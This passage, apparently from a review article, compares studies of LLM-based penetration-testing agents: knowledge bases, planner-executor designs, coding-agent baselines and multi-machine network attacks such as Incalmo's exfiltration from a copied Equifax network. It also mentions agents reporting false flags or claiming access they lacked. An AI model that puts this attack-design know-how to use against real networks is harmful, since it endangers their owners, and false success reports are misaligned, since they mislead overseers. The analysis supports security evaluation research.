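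Suppose a framework has an even chance of solving each of five challenges and always gets the same result on the other 17. With two runs per challenge, the versions with and without a knowledge base would typically differ by about two successful runs through chance alone. Only Cruiser's results differed by more than that. Together, the other five frameworks succeeded in 137 of 220 runs with their knowledge bases and 137 of 220 without them.

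Cruiser's seven additional successes are harder to attribute to chance, and the logs provide an explanation. The agent relied so heavily on the example passwords in its knowledge base that it often failed to get past a simple login page. Without the examples, it found the correct login details by trying other possibilities.

CTFSOLVER's four-point drop is small but probably also real, because it comes entirely from the challenge that the framework had solved with a ready-made script.

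Of the six knowledge bases Peng and colleagues tested, one substantially reduced performance, one helped on a single challenge, and four had no measurable effect. Their conclusion that knowledge bases often reduce performance is broader than these scores support.

### Why most of the material didn't help

Agents rarely looked anything up. LuaN1aoAgent completed a retrieval call in only 22 of its 44 runs, usually once, and retrieval never made up more than 1.8% of the tool calls in a run. Cruiser completed one in nine runs. Peng and colleagues found that language models tend not to use a retrieval tool unless the framework pushes them to. Low use also makes it less likely that retrieved text caused the small changes in LuaN1aoAgent's score.

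A framework can retrieve material automatically, without a request from the model. *CRAKEN* (2025) describes a system that adds hints whenever its planner assigns a task to an executor. The system's main knowledge base contains 1,298 solutions to capture-the-flag challenges. CTFAgent, from *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), searches one collection to help the model understand code it has received and another for material that matches the model's idea for an exploit. Automatic retrieval solves the problem of models seldom using retrieval, but it may put irrelevant material into the context more often.

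When agents in the Peng comparison did retrieve something, it often didn't fit the target. On one easy challenge, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition both retrieved advice about flaws in login tokens, but the way in was through a form. Both frameworks eventually abandoned the wrong idea, though XBow-Competition spent a long time on it first.

Material on the right topic can also mislead an agent if it is incomplete. One hard challenge required exploiting an unusual variant of a common web flaw, but the knowledge base described only the flaw, not the variant. After the usual methods failed, the model gradually concluded that the website had some other weakness.

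Memory and retrieval can fail together too. In another run, XBow-Competition retrieved two relevant pieces of advice in a row. It tried the first without success, then moved on to unrelated flaws without trying the second.

### When validated exploits helped

The challenge that CTFSOLVER solved with its script involved a publicly known flaw in an old version of the Apache web server. Peng and colleagues sorted the 30 runs from all 15 systems by how far the agent got:

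| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Did not connect the software version with the known flaw | 5 |
| Identified the flaw but could not exploit it fully | 17 |
| Captured the flag | 8 |

Most agents already had information about the flaw but lacked a working exploit, so a general description would have added little. In the 17 incomplete runs, they could read files on the server but never ran code on it.

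CTFSOLVER automatically ran its script for this exact flaw and captured the flag in both runs. Six other systems each succeeded once, which Peng and colleagues attribute to luck in constructing the exploit.

This was the only one of the 22 challenges listed as a public CVE. The others used newly written applications, so a collection of exploits for known flaws was unlikely to help with them. Vulhub is a much more favourable test of such a collection.

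Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, ran such a test with 70 targets from Vulhub and a similar collection, Vulfocus. They compared frameworks with and without a knowledge base of verified exploit templates. Each agent first had to identify the target's flaw. If it failed, they gave it the correct CVE number before asking it to exploit the flaw, so that they could measure exploitation separately from reconnaissance.

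The knowledge base helped with both tasks. Using Gemini 3 Pro, the framework Hexstrike-AI identified 38 of the 70 flaws without it and 61 with it. Successful exploits rose from 43 to 57, or from 61.4% to 81.4%. All five frameworks also improved on a subset of 50 targets:

| Framework | Flaws identified without | Flaws identified with | Exploits without | Exploits with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 27 | 45 | 33 | 45 |
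| CyberStrikeAI | 29 | 43 | 29 | 40 |
| RedAmon | 28 | 43 | 29 | 37 |
| Decepticon | 24 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| NeuroSploit | 26 | 42 | 27 | 31 |

The gains in identification are especially large and consistent. NeuroSploit's four additional exploits could be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the overall pattern. However, the exploitation tests weren't complete, because the researchers told an agent the name of any flaw it missed. The results also apply only to disclosed flaws. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement reflects the models' dependence on existing exploit templates.

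Both studies tested CyberStrikeAI. Verified templates helped it exploit 11 more of the 50 targets here, but removing its own knowledge base had no clear effect in the Peng comparison. The studies used different backbone models and knowledge-base contents, but the choice of targets probably explains much of the difference in results.

A simple calculation shows why the targets matter so much. Let *m* be the share of targets for which the knowledge base has matching material, *g* the increase in success on those targets and *h* the decrease on the others. The average change is

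*mg* − (1 − *m*)*h*.

If matching material raises the success rate on a target by 40 percentage points and irrelevant material lowers it by five, the knowledge base improves the average only when it covers more than 11% of the targets. If it covered one target in 22, the average success rate would fall by about three points.

An agent can use material from similar work even when it doesn't match the target exactly. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent framework whose agents can search two collections during a new task. One contains general security documents. The other is a long-term memory of earlier tasks, including vulnerability patterns, strategies that succeeded or failed, and commands that worked.

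They removed each in turn and tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, real software flaws in BountyBench, and vulnerabilities to reproduce in CyberGym.

| Version | Cybench | BountyBench exploits | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.1% | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| Without security documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 30.2% |
| Without long-term memory | 50.0% | 40.0% | 22.6% |

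Co-RedTeam's memory of earlier tasks helped more than its general documents on all three benchmarks. In a separate experiment on CyberGym, a version that started with an empty memory and added to it after each task gradually caught up with versions that started with expert-written entries. Tasks within a benchmark may resemble each other more than different clients' systems do, so the advantage could be smaller in practice. The agents also received the target's source code, which an outside tester usually doesn't have.

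## How much comes from the framework and how much from the model

A knowledge base, a written plan or a second agent often makes up for something the backbone model does badly, so it may stop helping once a newer model does that thing well. Dhakal and colleagues distinguish three sources of a high score: the model, the general software that lets it run commands and read the results, and the parts designed for penetration testing. A general-purpose coding agent has only the first two, which makes it a useful baseline.

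### Older frameworks with newer models

In February 2026, Deng and colleagues reported how five existing frameworks performed with four different models. These are the shares of XBOW challenges solved, using the best of three trials:

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (original) | 27% | 42% | 36% | 39% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 35% | 37% |
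| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 42% | 46% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 44% | 46% |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Gap between best and worst | 12 points | 9 points | 9 points | 9 points |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the scores by 11 points on average, about as much as the gap between the best and worst frameworks with GPT-4o.

Deng and colleagues infer that many designs compensated for temporary weaknesses in the models. PentestGPT's summariser made up for small context windows, separate roles helped models that followed long instructions poorly, and retrieved manuals supplied missing knowledge of security tools. Newer models have larger context windows and more knowledge of the tools, and they follow instructions better, so these components are less useful.

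One of their experiments fits this explanation. When they gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, not far below the 42% it reached with GPT-5. Documentation and a better model may therefore have solved some of the same problems. A fuller test would also add the documentation to the GPT-5 version, where the gain should be smaller if this inference is right.

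The evidence that the frameworks converged is weaker than it first appears. Deng and colleagues divide the gap by the lowest score, which gives a fall from 44% (12/27) to 22.5% (9/40). Much of that fall comes from the rise in the lowest score. The gap itself shrank by only three percentage points, and XBOW scores in their later experiments varied by two or three points between trials. As a share of the lowest failure rate, the gap hardly changed, going from 20% to 18%.

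They also report that the gap on the 13 PentestGPT machines fell from two machines to one, but that excludes Cochise. Cochise completed four machines with either model, while the best framework went from six to eight, so with Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four. The XBOW gap did not keep shrinking either. The four older frameworks that Deng and colleagues retested were still eight to 11 points apart with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

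PentestGPT v2 led the best of four other frameworks by 24 to 31 points on XBOW in all six model configurations, so better models had not made all frameworks equivalent. Deng and colleagues attribute the lead to v2's focus on lasting problems, such as planning a long attack, while the older designs mostly dealt with temporary ones. They tested v2 only with the later models, so the results can't show whether its lead is growing or shrinking.

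The older frameworks, by contrast, no longer had much advantage over a very simple agent. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, they solved 50% to 61% of the XBOW challenges, and the terminal-only agent in the v2 ablation solved 54%.

### Five functions added to three frameworks

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) examined what earlier frameworks were missing. It covered PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, which also recommends repairs. All three used GPT-4. The researchers used PentestGPT's public code and rebuilt the other two from their published descriptions.

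The tasks came from Hack The Box, VulnHub and Metasploitable, another deliberately vulnerable system. They fell into seven categories, from reconnaissance to attacks on Active Directory. A person could intervene when an agent needed help, and the main score was the share of sub-tasks completed. Huang and colleagues then considered five additions:

- Shared memory keeps earlier results available in later phases.
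- Messaging passes one module's output to another in a structured form.
- Context-dependent tool use stops the agent from making unnecessary or repeated tool calls.
- Adaptive planning changes the order of goals or the method after a failure.
- Monitoring watches for events on the network so that the agent can react to them.

They report the effect of each addition separately, in percentage points:

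| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messaging | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Context-dependent tool use | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

The largest gain came from adaptive planning in two frameworks and from messaging in PentestGPT. Monitoring helped with attacks that intercept traffic between two machines, a category in which every original system had scored zero.

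However, the original score and the five gains add up to exactly 100% for all three frameworks. Five separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that result three times, since two functions would often fix the same failure and some failures would remain. Huang and colleagues seem instead to have assigned each failed sub-task to a function that might have prevented it. The numbers are therefore a reasonable guide to what they thought each framework lacked, but weak evidence of how much each function would add.

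The study's overall scores also don't reliably show whether GPT-4 did better without a framework. GPT-4 alone has an overall score of 72.7%, well above all three original frameworks. That figure is the simple average of its scores in the seven categories, but the same calculation gives 73.3% for PenHeal and 68.6% for PentestGPT, not the 52.1% and 41.2% in the table above. No single set of category weights could produce the reported scores, because GPT-4 and PenHeal are about 20 points apart overall but never differ by more than ten points in any category.

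Judging by the category results, GPT-4 alone did about as well as PenHeal and slightly better than PentestGPT. The frameworks didn't clearly help, but these results don't show that they seriously hurt performance.

### Coding agents with a short prompt

With little more than a terminal and a short prompt, Kimi CLI and Claude Code both outscored nine of the 13 specialised frameworks in the April 2026 study by Peng and colleagues. Two of the frameworks were built on the same coding agents, which allows a closer comparison:

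| System | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi CLI | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| XBow-Competition, built on Kimi CLI | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| Claude Code | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer, built on Claude Code | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |

XBow-Competition's lead over Kimi CLI comes from a single extra success on a hard challenge. Its additional instructions and knowledge base made no difference to its points on easy or medium challenges.

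Peng and colleagues attribute the baselines' high scores to the freedom a terminal gives them and to the mature context management of commercial coding agents. They also see a limit to the baselines' performance on hard challenges, and suggest that general-purpose memory doesn't keep track of the findings that matter in a long attack.

That explanation is plausible, but the scores don't show that specialised frameworks generally overcame the problem. The 13 frameworks together succeeded in 12 of their 104 runs on hard challenges (11.5%), compared with two of 16 (12.5%) for the two baselines.

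**The choice of coding agent.** Dhakal and colleagues reported a larger test in July 2026. They ran three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on all 104 XBOW challenges with GPT-5, the same 75-cent limit per challenge and no security-specific parts. They also gave Codex two different security prompts. Each version made two passes through the benchmark:

| System, all using GPT-5 | Challenges solved in each pass | Average |
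|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 and 70 | 67.3% |
| Codex with a security prompt for the whole system | 60 and 68 | 61.5% |
| Codex with a detailed task prompt | 64 and 58 | 58.7% |
| OpenCode | 57 and 54 | 53.4% |
| Pi | 58 and 46 | 50.0% |

Neither security prompt helped, and both made the test more expensive. Two passes each are too few to establish how much harm they did, but the results give no reason to think that detailed instructions alone improve a good coding agent.

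The choice of coding agent mattered more. Codex averaged 14 points more than OpenCode and 17 more than Pi. It also cost more than twice as much per pass, partly because the other two gave up earlier on many failed attempts. Codex may also have benefited from being designed around OpenAI's models.

The choice of baseline affects how much credit a specialised framework seems to deserve. MAPTA, a 2025 framework with separate roles for coordinating the test, running commands and validating exploits, solved 76.9% of XBOW with GPT-5. It led Codex by 9.6 points and Pi by 27, so comparing it only with Pi would make the framework's contribution look almost three times as large. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 led Codex by only three to five points. MAPTA also cost less per challenge than Codex, at 21 cents compared with 27.

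Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, because Dhakal and colleagues took the frameworks' scores from the original papers. The frameworks' advantage over Codex also disappears if Codex gets a second try. With two passes combined, Codex solved 77.9% of the challenges with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2.

Software engineering offers similar evidence that general agent software matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026), which calls a framework a "harness", reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard framework and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (October 2026) cites another programming benchmark in which changing the framework shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4.

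### Changing the model inside a framework

Peng and colleagues also ran two of the best frameworks, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, with five models. These are their April 2026 scores out of 130:

| Backbone model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner-v3.2 | 91 | 68 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 (default) | 88 | 77 | 11 |
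| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | 19 |

Claude Opus 4.6 raised CTFSOLVER's score by 18 points and XBow-Competition's by 22. GPT-5.2 lowered CTFSOLVER's score by 14 points and XBow-Competition's by 22, although it ranked high on general programming benchmarks. With Gemini, the ranking of the two frameworks reversed.

The ten scores average 83.6. Differences between the models' averages account for about 73% of the variance in the scores, and the ten-point difference between the frameworks' averages accounts for about 12%. The rest comes from particular combinations of model and framework, and from chance.

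This comparison doesn't show that the model generally matters six times as much as the framework, because both frameworks were among the best in the study. With the model fixed, scores across all 13 frameworks ranged from 18 to 88 points, a wider range than any change of model produced in either of these two. A poor framework can lower the score by more than a better model raises it, but once the framework is good, the choice of model may matter more.

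Part of the drop with GPT-5.2 comes from XBow-Competition's rule that any reply without a tool call ends the test. A progress summary sent without a tool call can therefore end the test prematurely.

Even an occasional pause has a large effect. If a model writes such a reply in a share *s* of its rounds, independently each time, the chance that the test is still running after *n* rounds is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

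With *s* = 3%, the chance is 54% after 20 rounds, 22% after 50 and 5% after 100, so a short attack will often finish in time but a long one probably won't. The model may be able to continue, but the framework never prompts it to.

XBow-Competition's scores partly fit this pattern. With GPT-5.2, its score fell by four points on easy challenges and 18 on medium ones. Its score on hard challenges stayed at ten, but that represents only two successful runs. The drop also has another cause, as the logs show that GPT-5.2 reported several false flags. Peng and colleagues did not repeat the test with a different stopping rule, so it is unknown how much the rule lowered the scores.

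A framework could instead require an explicit call to a "finish" tool, or ask the model to continue if it hasn't submitted a flag. Either change would prevent accidental endings, though a hopeless attempt might then run until it reached the limit. *AutoLab* (2026) describes a similar problem outside security. Models in a minimal framework tended to submit their work too early, so the researchers added a prompt encouraging them to keep working.

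In CTFSOLVER, GPT-5.2 instead repeatedly called a tool that summarised its findings, then stopped without using the summary to explore further. The same model solved about 80% of the full XBOW set in Codex, so its low scores in these two frameworks probably aren't simply due to a lack of ability.

A limit on rounds can also suit one model better than another. With Gemini, some of CTFSOLVER's attacking agents were close to a solution when they reached their 30-round limit, and the framework scored 0 on hard challenges. XBow-Competition, which allows 100 rounds, scored 15 on those challenges with the same model.

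A better model can make use of a component that previously did nothing. XBow-Competition includes a second agent for separate jobs, but the main agent called it only when the backbone model was Claude Opus 4.6, so an ablation with the default model would have shown no benefit from it. On one hard challenge, Opus identified the flaw and handed the exploitation to the second agent, which captured the flag working from a fresh context window without the earlier failed attempts.

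### Results with the newest models

In July 2026, Dhakal and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, the newest model in a controlled comparison of this kind. Codex's average score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. This 25-point gain is more than twice MAPTA's lead over Codex.

Dhakal and colleagues also raised GPT-5.5's spending limit from 75 cents to five dollars per challenge, but the larger budget explains only part of the improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for 75 cents or less each, while GPT-5 solved 81 over both its passes. Training data could explain some of the rest, since the XBOW challenges are public. The researchers gave every target a new random flag, so a model couldn't repeat an old one, but it may have learned how some of the challenges work.

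Scores on XBOW are now too high for the benchmark to distinguish frameworks well. Codex with GPT-5.5 left eight challenges unsolved in each of two passes, so a perfect framework could beat it by only 7.7 percentage points. Five challenges remained unsolved after both passes.

A framework could still save money. With GPT-5.5, failed attempts cost $3.47 on average and successful ones 44 cents. The eight failures made up about 40% of the cost of one run through all the challenges. A planner that stopped hopeless attempts early could avoid some of that cost, provided it didn't also abandon challenges that Codex would eventually solve.

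In December 2025 results, CheckMate cost roughly half as much as Claude Code, which supports the case that frameworks improve efficiency. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) credits the saving to the framework alone because both systems used the same model, but much of it may come from CheckMate's library of ready-made commands.

Studies of later models haven't isolated the framework's contribution. *Big Enough to Break Out* (September 2026) compares the original PentestGPT running on Kimi K2.5 with the autonomous version running on Claude Opus 4.8. Because both the model and the framework change, the comparison can't identify the cause of any improvement, as the paper acknowledges. No published study appears to compare a specialised framework with a general coding agent using a model released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6.

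In the best available evidence on short web challenges, a framework leads Codex by three to ten points with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Whether any of that lead remains with newer models is unknown. A framework may help more on longer attacks, but there is less evidence for this.

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a deliberately small framework of 630 lines of code, with a planner and an executor. In results published in May 2026, the framework took over all three GOAD domains in three of five runs with Claude Opus 4.7, and did equally well with the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In pilot runs, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent without a way to manage long tasks, broke into the network but did not progress to a multi-stage attack. Happe and Cito caution that the pilot covered one agent with one model, and they expect tasks to need less framework code as models improve.

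## Which designs helped on networks of several machines

Happe and Cito's minimal coding agent got stuck on GOAD when it had to use a first success to reach other machines. Frameworks have tried quite different ways of handling this step.

### Why a second machine changes the task

An agent attacking a single machine always works from the same place, but on a network, what it can reach depends on which machines it already controls. Suppose a network has a public web server, an office computer and a database that accepts connections only from the web server. A scan from outside will not find the database, but the same scan from the captured web server will. A password from the office computer may work on the database, on the web server or on neither. The agent has to remember which machines it controls, which account it has on each, and what it can reach from them.

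This record grows quickly. A network of *n* machines has *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way connections, or 2,450 for 50 machines. Twenty passwords and 50 machines make 1,000 combinations. Most of these don't help the attack, but the agent doesn't know in advance which ones will.

Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, describe such an attack as a graph

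*G* = (*S*, *A*, *S*₀, *S*₉),

where *S* is the set of states the attacker can be in, such as having access to a particular server. *A* ⊆ *S* × *S* contains the actions that lead from one state to another, *S*₀ the starting states and *S*₉ the goals. An attack succeeds completely if its path passes through every goal. The graph for their 50-host copy of the network in the 2017 Equifax data breach has 246 states.

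In the first version of the study, models wrote their own commands on ten networks of 25 to 50 hosts, and none completed an attack. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the best result, copying one of 25 files on a single network. PentestGPT reached no goals when a person ran only the commands it spelled out.

For the current version, Singer and colleagues read the logs of ExpertPromptShell, which also has the model write shell commands and was the best earlier system in their tests. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of its tasks could not contribute to a successful attack. Among the relevant tasks, 6% to 41% used incorrect commands. The history also filled up with details. One run ended with 54,000 tokens of context after 108 commands, and a single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

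### Incalmo: five tasks instead of a terminal

Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo so that the model never has to write a command. It can request five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Each cycle works like this:

1. The planner, a language model, writes a short Python function that requests tasks or looks up stored information. One function can request the same task for many machines.
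2. Ordinary code translates each task into commands and runs them.
3. The code reads the output and updates a database of what the framework knows about the network.
4. The planner receives the important results and errors, and chooses what to do next.

A separate service searches the database for possible routes to machines the agent hasn't captured. Another keeps control of captured machines, so later tasks don't have to repeat the original break-in. The researchers call the programs in step 2 "task agents", but the standard ones contain no language model.

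With Incalmo, models in the first version reached every goal on five of the ten networks and some goals on four more. The current version has 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell on all of them with Claude Sonnet 4, giving each system five trials of up to 75 minutes per network. The goals, or critical assets, were important machines or data:

| Result over five trials | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
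|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half the assets, all trials combined | 21 | 0 |
| Every asset, all trials combined | 9 | 0 |

The first row is a lenient pass@5 score, since one asset in one trial counts as a success. But Incalmo's lead is just as clear under the stricter measures. It took only 54 minutes to copy data from all 48 databases in the Equifax network, and the most expensive trial cost only about $15.

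Incalmo often succeeded only partially because the planner stopped after capturing one asset. The route-finding service could have listed further options, but the planner didn't request them. The three networks where Incalmo failed entirely required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the planner didn't account for the fact that the two could give different results.

### What Incalmo's ablation credits

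The ablations used the ten original networks. Most of them covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the last two rows below come from a smaller experiment with Sonnet 3.5 on three of the networks:

| Version | Networks with at least one captured asset |
|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Planner can't query the database or the route finder | 1 to 5 fewer |
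| 19 small ready-made tasks instead of five large ones | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Sonnet 3.5 carries out all five large tasks | 0 of 3 |
| Sonnet 3.5 carries out only the moves between machines | 3 of 3 |

The high-level tasks made the largest difference. Without them, the model could still choose from 19 ready-made actions that mirrored Incalmo's library, so syntax errors in commands are unlikely to explain why it failed completely. More likely, the model couldn't assemble the small actions into a long attack. The high-level tasks include some of this planning. For example, the code that copies data out also finds the shortest path back to the attacker's machine.

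In the experiment with Sonnet 3.5, separating the planner from the executor wasn't enough when language models filled both roles, even though the executors could still use Incalmo's services. Singer and colleagues saw similar results with Sonnet 4. But they allowed each executor only ten interactions per task, so a higher limit might have helped.

Smaller models using Incalmo captured every asset on five of the ten networks, while larger models using ExpertPromptShell did so on none. The Incalmo paper concludes that its layer matters more than model size. That is a fair reading of these results, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, so it may not hold for newer ones.

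Later models need the layer somewhat less. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can successfully attack a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit. According to Anthropic, the model succeeded in two of five trials on one simulated network using only a terminal. But without the specialised tools, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested.

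### Cochise: a lasting plan and disposable executors

Cochise also separates planning from execution, but its executor is a language model that writes its own commands. The test starts on a Linux machine inside the network, on the assumption that an attacker has already gained access.

The planner keeps a task tree like PentestGPT's. In each round, it selects one task and gives it to a new executor with any background the executor needs. The executor works in a ReAct loop until it judges the task complete or reaches a limit, then returns a summary. The framework deletes the executor's history to keep contexts short, so only the planner can connect findings from different tasks.

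Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested the first version with OpenAI's o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. They ran it on GOAD six times, for two hours each. Every run captured at least one user account, and the six runs made 11 captures in total, covering five different accounts. On average, 6.5 promising leads remained when time ran out.

About 36% of the commands were invalid. The executor could often fix them when a tool printed a helpful error message, and when it couldn't, the planner could suggest another approach. However, each new executor had to work out the correct usage again because the framework had deleted the previous executor's history.

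Information was also lost when the planner handed tasks to executors. In one example, an executor obtained a password hash (a scrambled form of a password), and the planner recorded it in the tree. The planner then told the next executor to crack the hash but didn't include it in the instructions. Executors in this position searched the machine for a saved copy or tried to obtain the hash again.

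A strong planner seems to have been necessary. In early tests, Happe and Cito let GPT-4o update the plan, and the system could no longer complete multi-step attacks. But planning with o1 was expensive, accounting for 94% of the model fees.

The 2026 version adds a store of findings and captured accounts that both components can write to. It also sends the planner a summary of each task instead of the full output. The planner still has to choose which details to give an executor, so the store only partly addresses the missing hash. These are the average results on GOAD:

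| Measure | 2025, o1 and GPT-4o | 2026, Gemini 3 Flash | 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Accounts captured per hour | 0.9 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Model fees per hour | $11.58 | $1.75 | $21.35 |
| Model fees per account | $17.47 | $0.11 | $0.74 |

The 2025 figure for accounts per hour uses the run totals, but the fee per account averages the six runs' separate ratios, so the three runs with only one account raise it. Dividing total fees by all 11 accounts gives $12.63.

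The number of accounts overstates the improvement because an agent can compromise many at once. If it captures a domain controller, the server that manages a domain's accounts, it can obtain the credentials of every user stored there. Opus's rate also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 accounts per hour. Since both the models and the framework changed between the two studies, we can't tell from the results how much the new design helped.

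Happe and Cito themselves say that splitting the planner from the executor isn't strictly necessary for successful attacks on GOAD. Their evidence is the minimal coding agent's initial break-in, which doesn't show whether the split helps with the longer work that follows.

### Building in knowledge of a network

Incalmo and Cochise both contain knowledge about the networks they attack, but in different forms. Most of Incalmo's knowledge is in its code, as a fixed set of tasks, a library of exploits, programs that interpret tool output, and rules for finding routes. This code lets small models do routine work reliably enough. Happe and Cito count 4,902 lines in Incalmo's core code and 630 in Cochise's.

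Incalmo can only use methods that someone has added. Its standard design covers known vulnerabilities, and the first version contained five exploits. Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop the toolkit, says some tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. Incalmo's developers also designed the test networks, so the 37 successes show how well it works when its library fits the target, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar company network.

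Most of the knowledge built into Cochise is in its prompt, which describes an Active Directory network, sets rules for the attack and gives advice on a few awkward tools. In the 2025 tests, the researchers also supplied a list of likely usernames. They can adapt the framework to another kind of network by rewriting the prompt instead of programming new tasks.

Cochise can also improvise, and its executors used 72 different command-line tools across the six runs in 2025. They recognised a password in a script they found in a shared folder, but they couldn't use a hint in a letter between two employees. Almost all of their attempts with one password-cracking tool failed because the input was in the wrong format. Happe and Cito suggest adding a dedicated password-cracking function with better error messages, which would make Cochise slightly more like Incalmo.

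PentestGPT v2, which captured four of GOAD's five hosts, lies somewhere between the two. Its typed tools check routine settings, but it has no complete library of tasks for one kind of network. The three frameworks' scores don't show which balance is best, because the tests differ in their models, goals and starting positions, and Incalmo was tested on different networks.

### Where longer attacks stalled

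Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, looked at where agents get stuck instead of comparing success rates. Their system, Autonomous Adversary, has four main parts:

- An orchestrator, which is the planner, writes the plan and keeps track of the attack.
- An executor runs the proposed commands and returns the output.
- A validator compares the output with the goal of the current task, then decides whether to continue, retry or stop.
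- A memory stores earlier plans, actions, results and lessons.

The test network has separate subnets and several domains, each with its own controller. In the first scenario, the agent starts with an ordinary account on a workstation. In the second, it starts with administrator access to a server that connects to other parts of the network. A security expert solved both by hand and divided the first into nine tasks and the second into ten.

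Six models attempted the scenarios in three modes, though some combinations are missing. Depending on the mode, the agent received the expert's list of tasks, wrote its own list from a stated objective, or explored the network before setting its own intermediate goals. For each combination, the researchers selected the run that made the most progress. Five language models then judged what had limited that run.

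The agents had the most difficulty obtaining credentials and moving between machines. In the second scenario, no agent with the expert's task list reached the last three of the ten tasks. One recurring mistake was assuming that a password for one domain account would work for another. When it didn't, the agent often switched tools without dropping the assumption.

Agents that wrote their own task lists for the second scenario usually got stuck while trying to take control of the next machine. Some commands contained unfilled placeholders or pointed to the wrong program. In other cases, the agent treated the start of a process as proof that it had gained control. This mistake is particularly harmful on a network because every later task then relies on access the agent doesn't have.

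The validator was supposed to catch such mistakes, but it used the same model as the planner and may have made the same errors. Another model rated the caution of the validator's explanations from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 when the validator reported a failure and 0.70 when it reported a success. The judges attributed the problems at least partly to the validator or other framework code in 72% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the scenario and mode.

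The judges also recorded whether the agent had meaningfully changed its approach after a failure. These are the assessments that found no such change, for the four models with the most complete results:

| Source of the task list | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Model, from the objective | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Model, after exploring the network | 20 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

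An expert's list was associated with better adaptation in the first scenario but not in the second. Each cell covers only three or four runs, so more runs could easily change the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 was a clear exception in the first scenario, where it worked from its own list, gave up on one way of obtaining credentials, tried another and completed the objective.

These results come from each model's best runs, so they can't show how often a typical run fails. No human checked the diagnoses against the logs, and the judges often disagreed. At least four of the five chose the same main cause in only 12 of the 23 runs compared across models.

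### Lessons that appear more than once

The best-supported design stores findings outside the model's history and makes them available to later tasks. Incalmo succeeded on fewer networks when its planner couldn't query the stored information, and PentestGPT v2 captured a fourth GOAD host when Deng and colleagues added its memory system. The missing hash in Cochise's 2025 tests shows how a planner and executor can fail when a stored fact doesn't reach the component that needs it.

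Several studies also found agents repeating an unproductive approach. Cochise's planner repeatedly assigned essentially the same task at some point in all six of its 2025 runs. Happe and Cito propose limiting how many consecutive rounds the planner can spend on one lead before it has to try another. This resembles PentestGPT v2's rule for dropping branches, but neither study measured the effect of such a rule separately.

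The evidence for separating the planner from the executor is weaker, although all three systems in this section do it. The separation keeps contexts short, but Incalmo failed when language models carried out all its tasks, and Autonomous Adversary still got stuck on commands and false assumptions. Cochise did well with a language model in both roles, but it was tested on GOAD and used newer models.

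None of these tests included a defender who watched the network and responded, and Lohrasbi and colleagues imposed no penalty for being detected. GOAD can, however, lock an account after too many wrong passwords, and Cochise's planner sometimes postponed further attempts to avoid this. A real defender could disconnect a captured machine or change a stolen password, which would make the framework's stored findings wrong.

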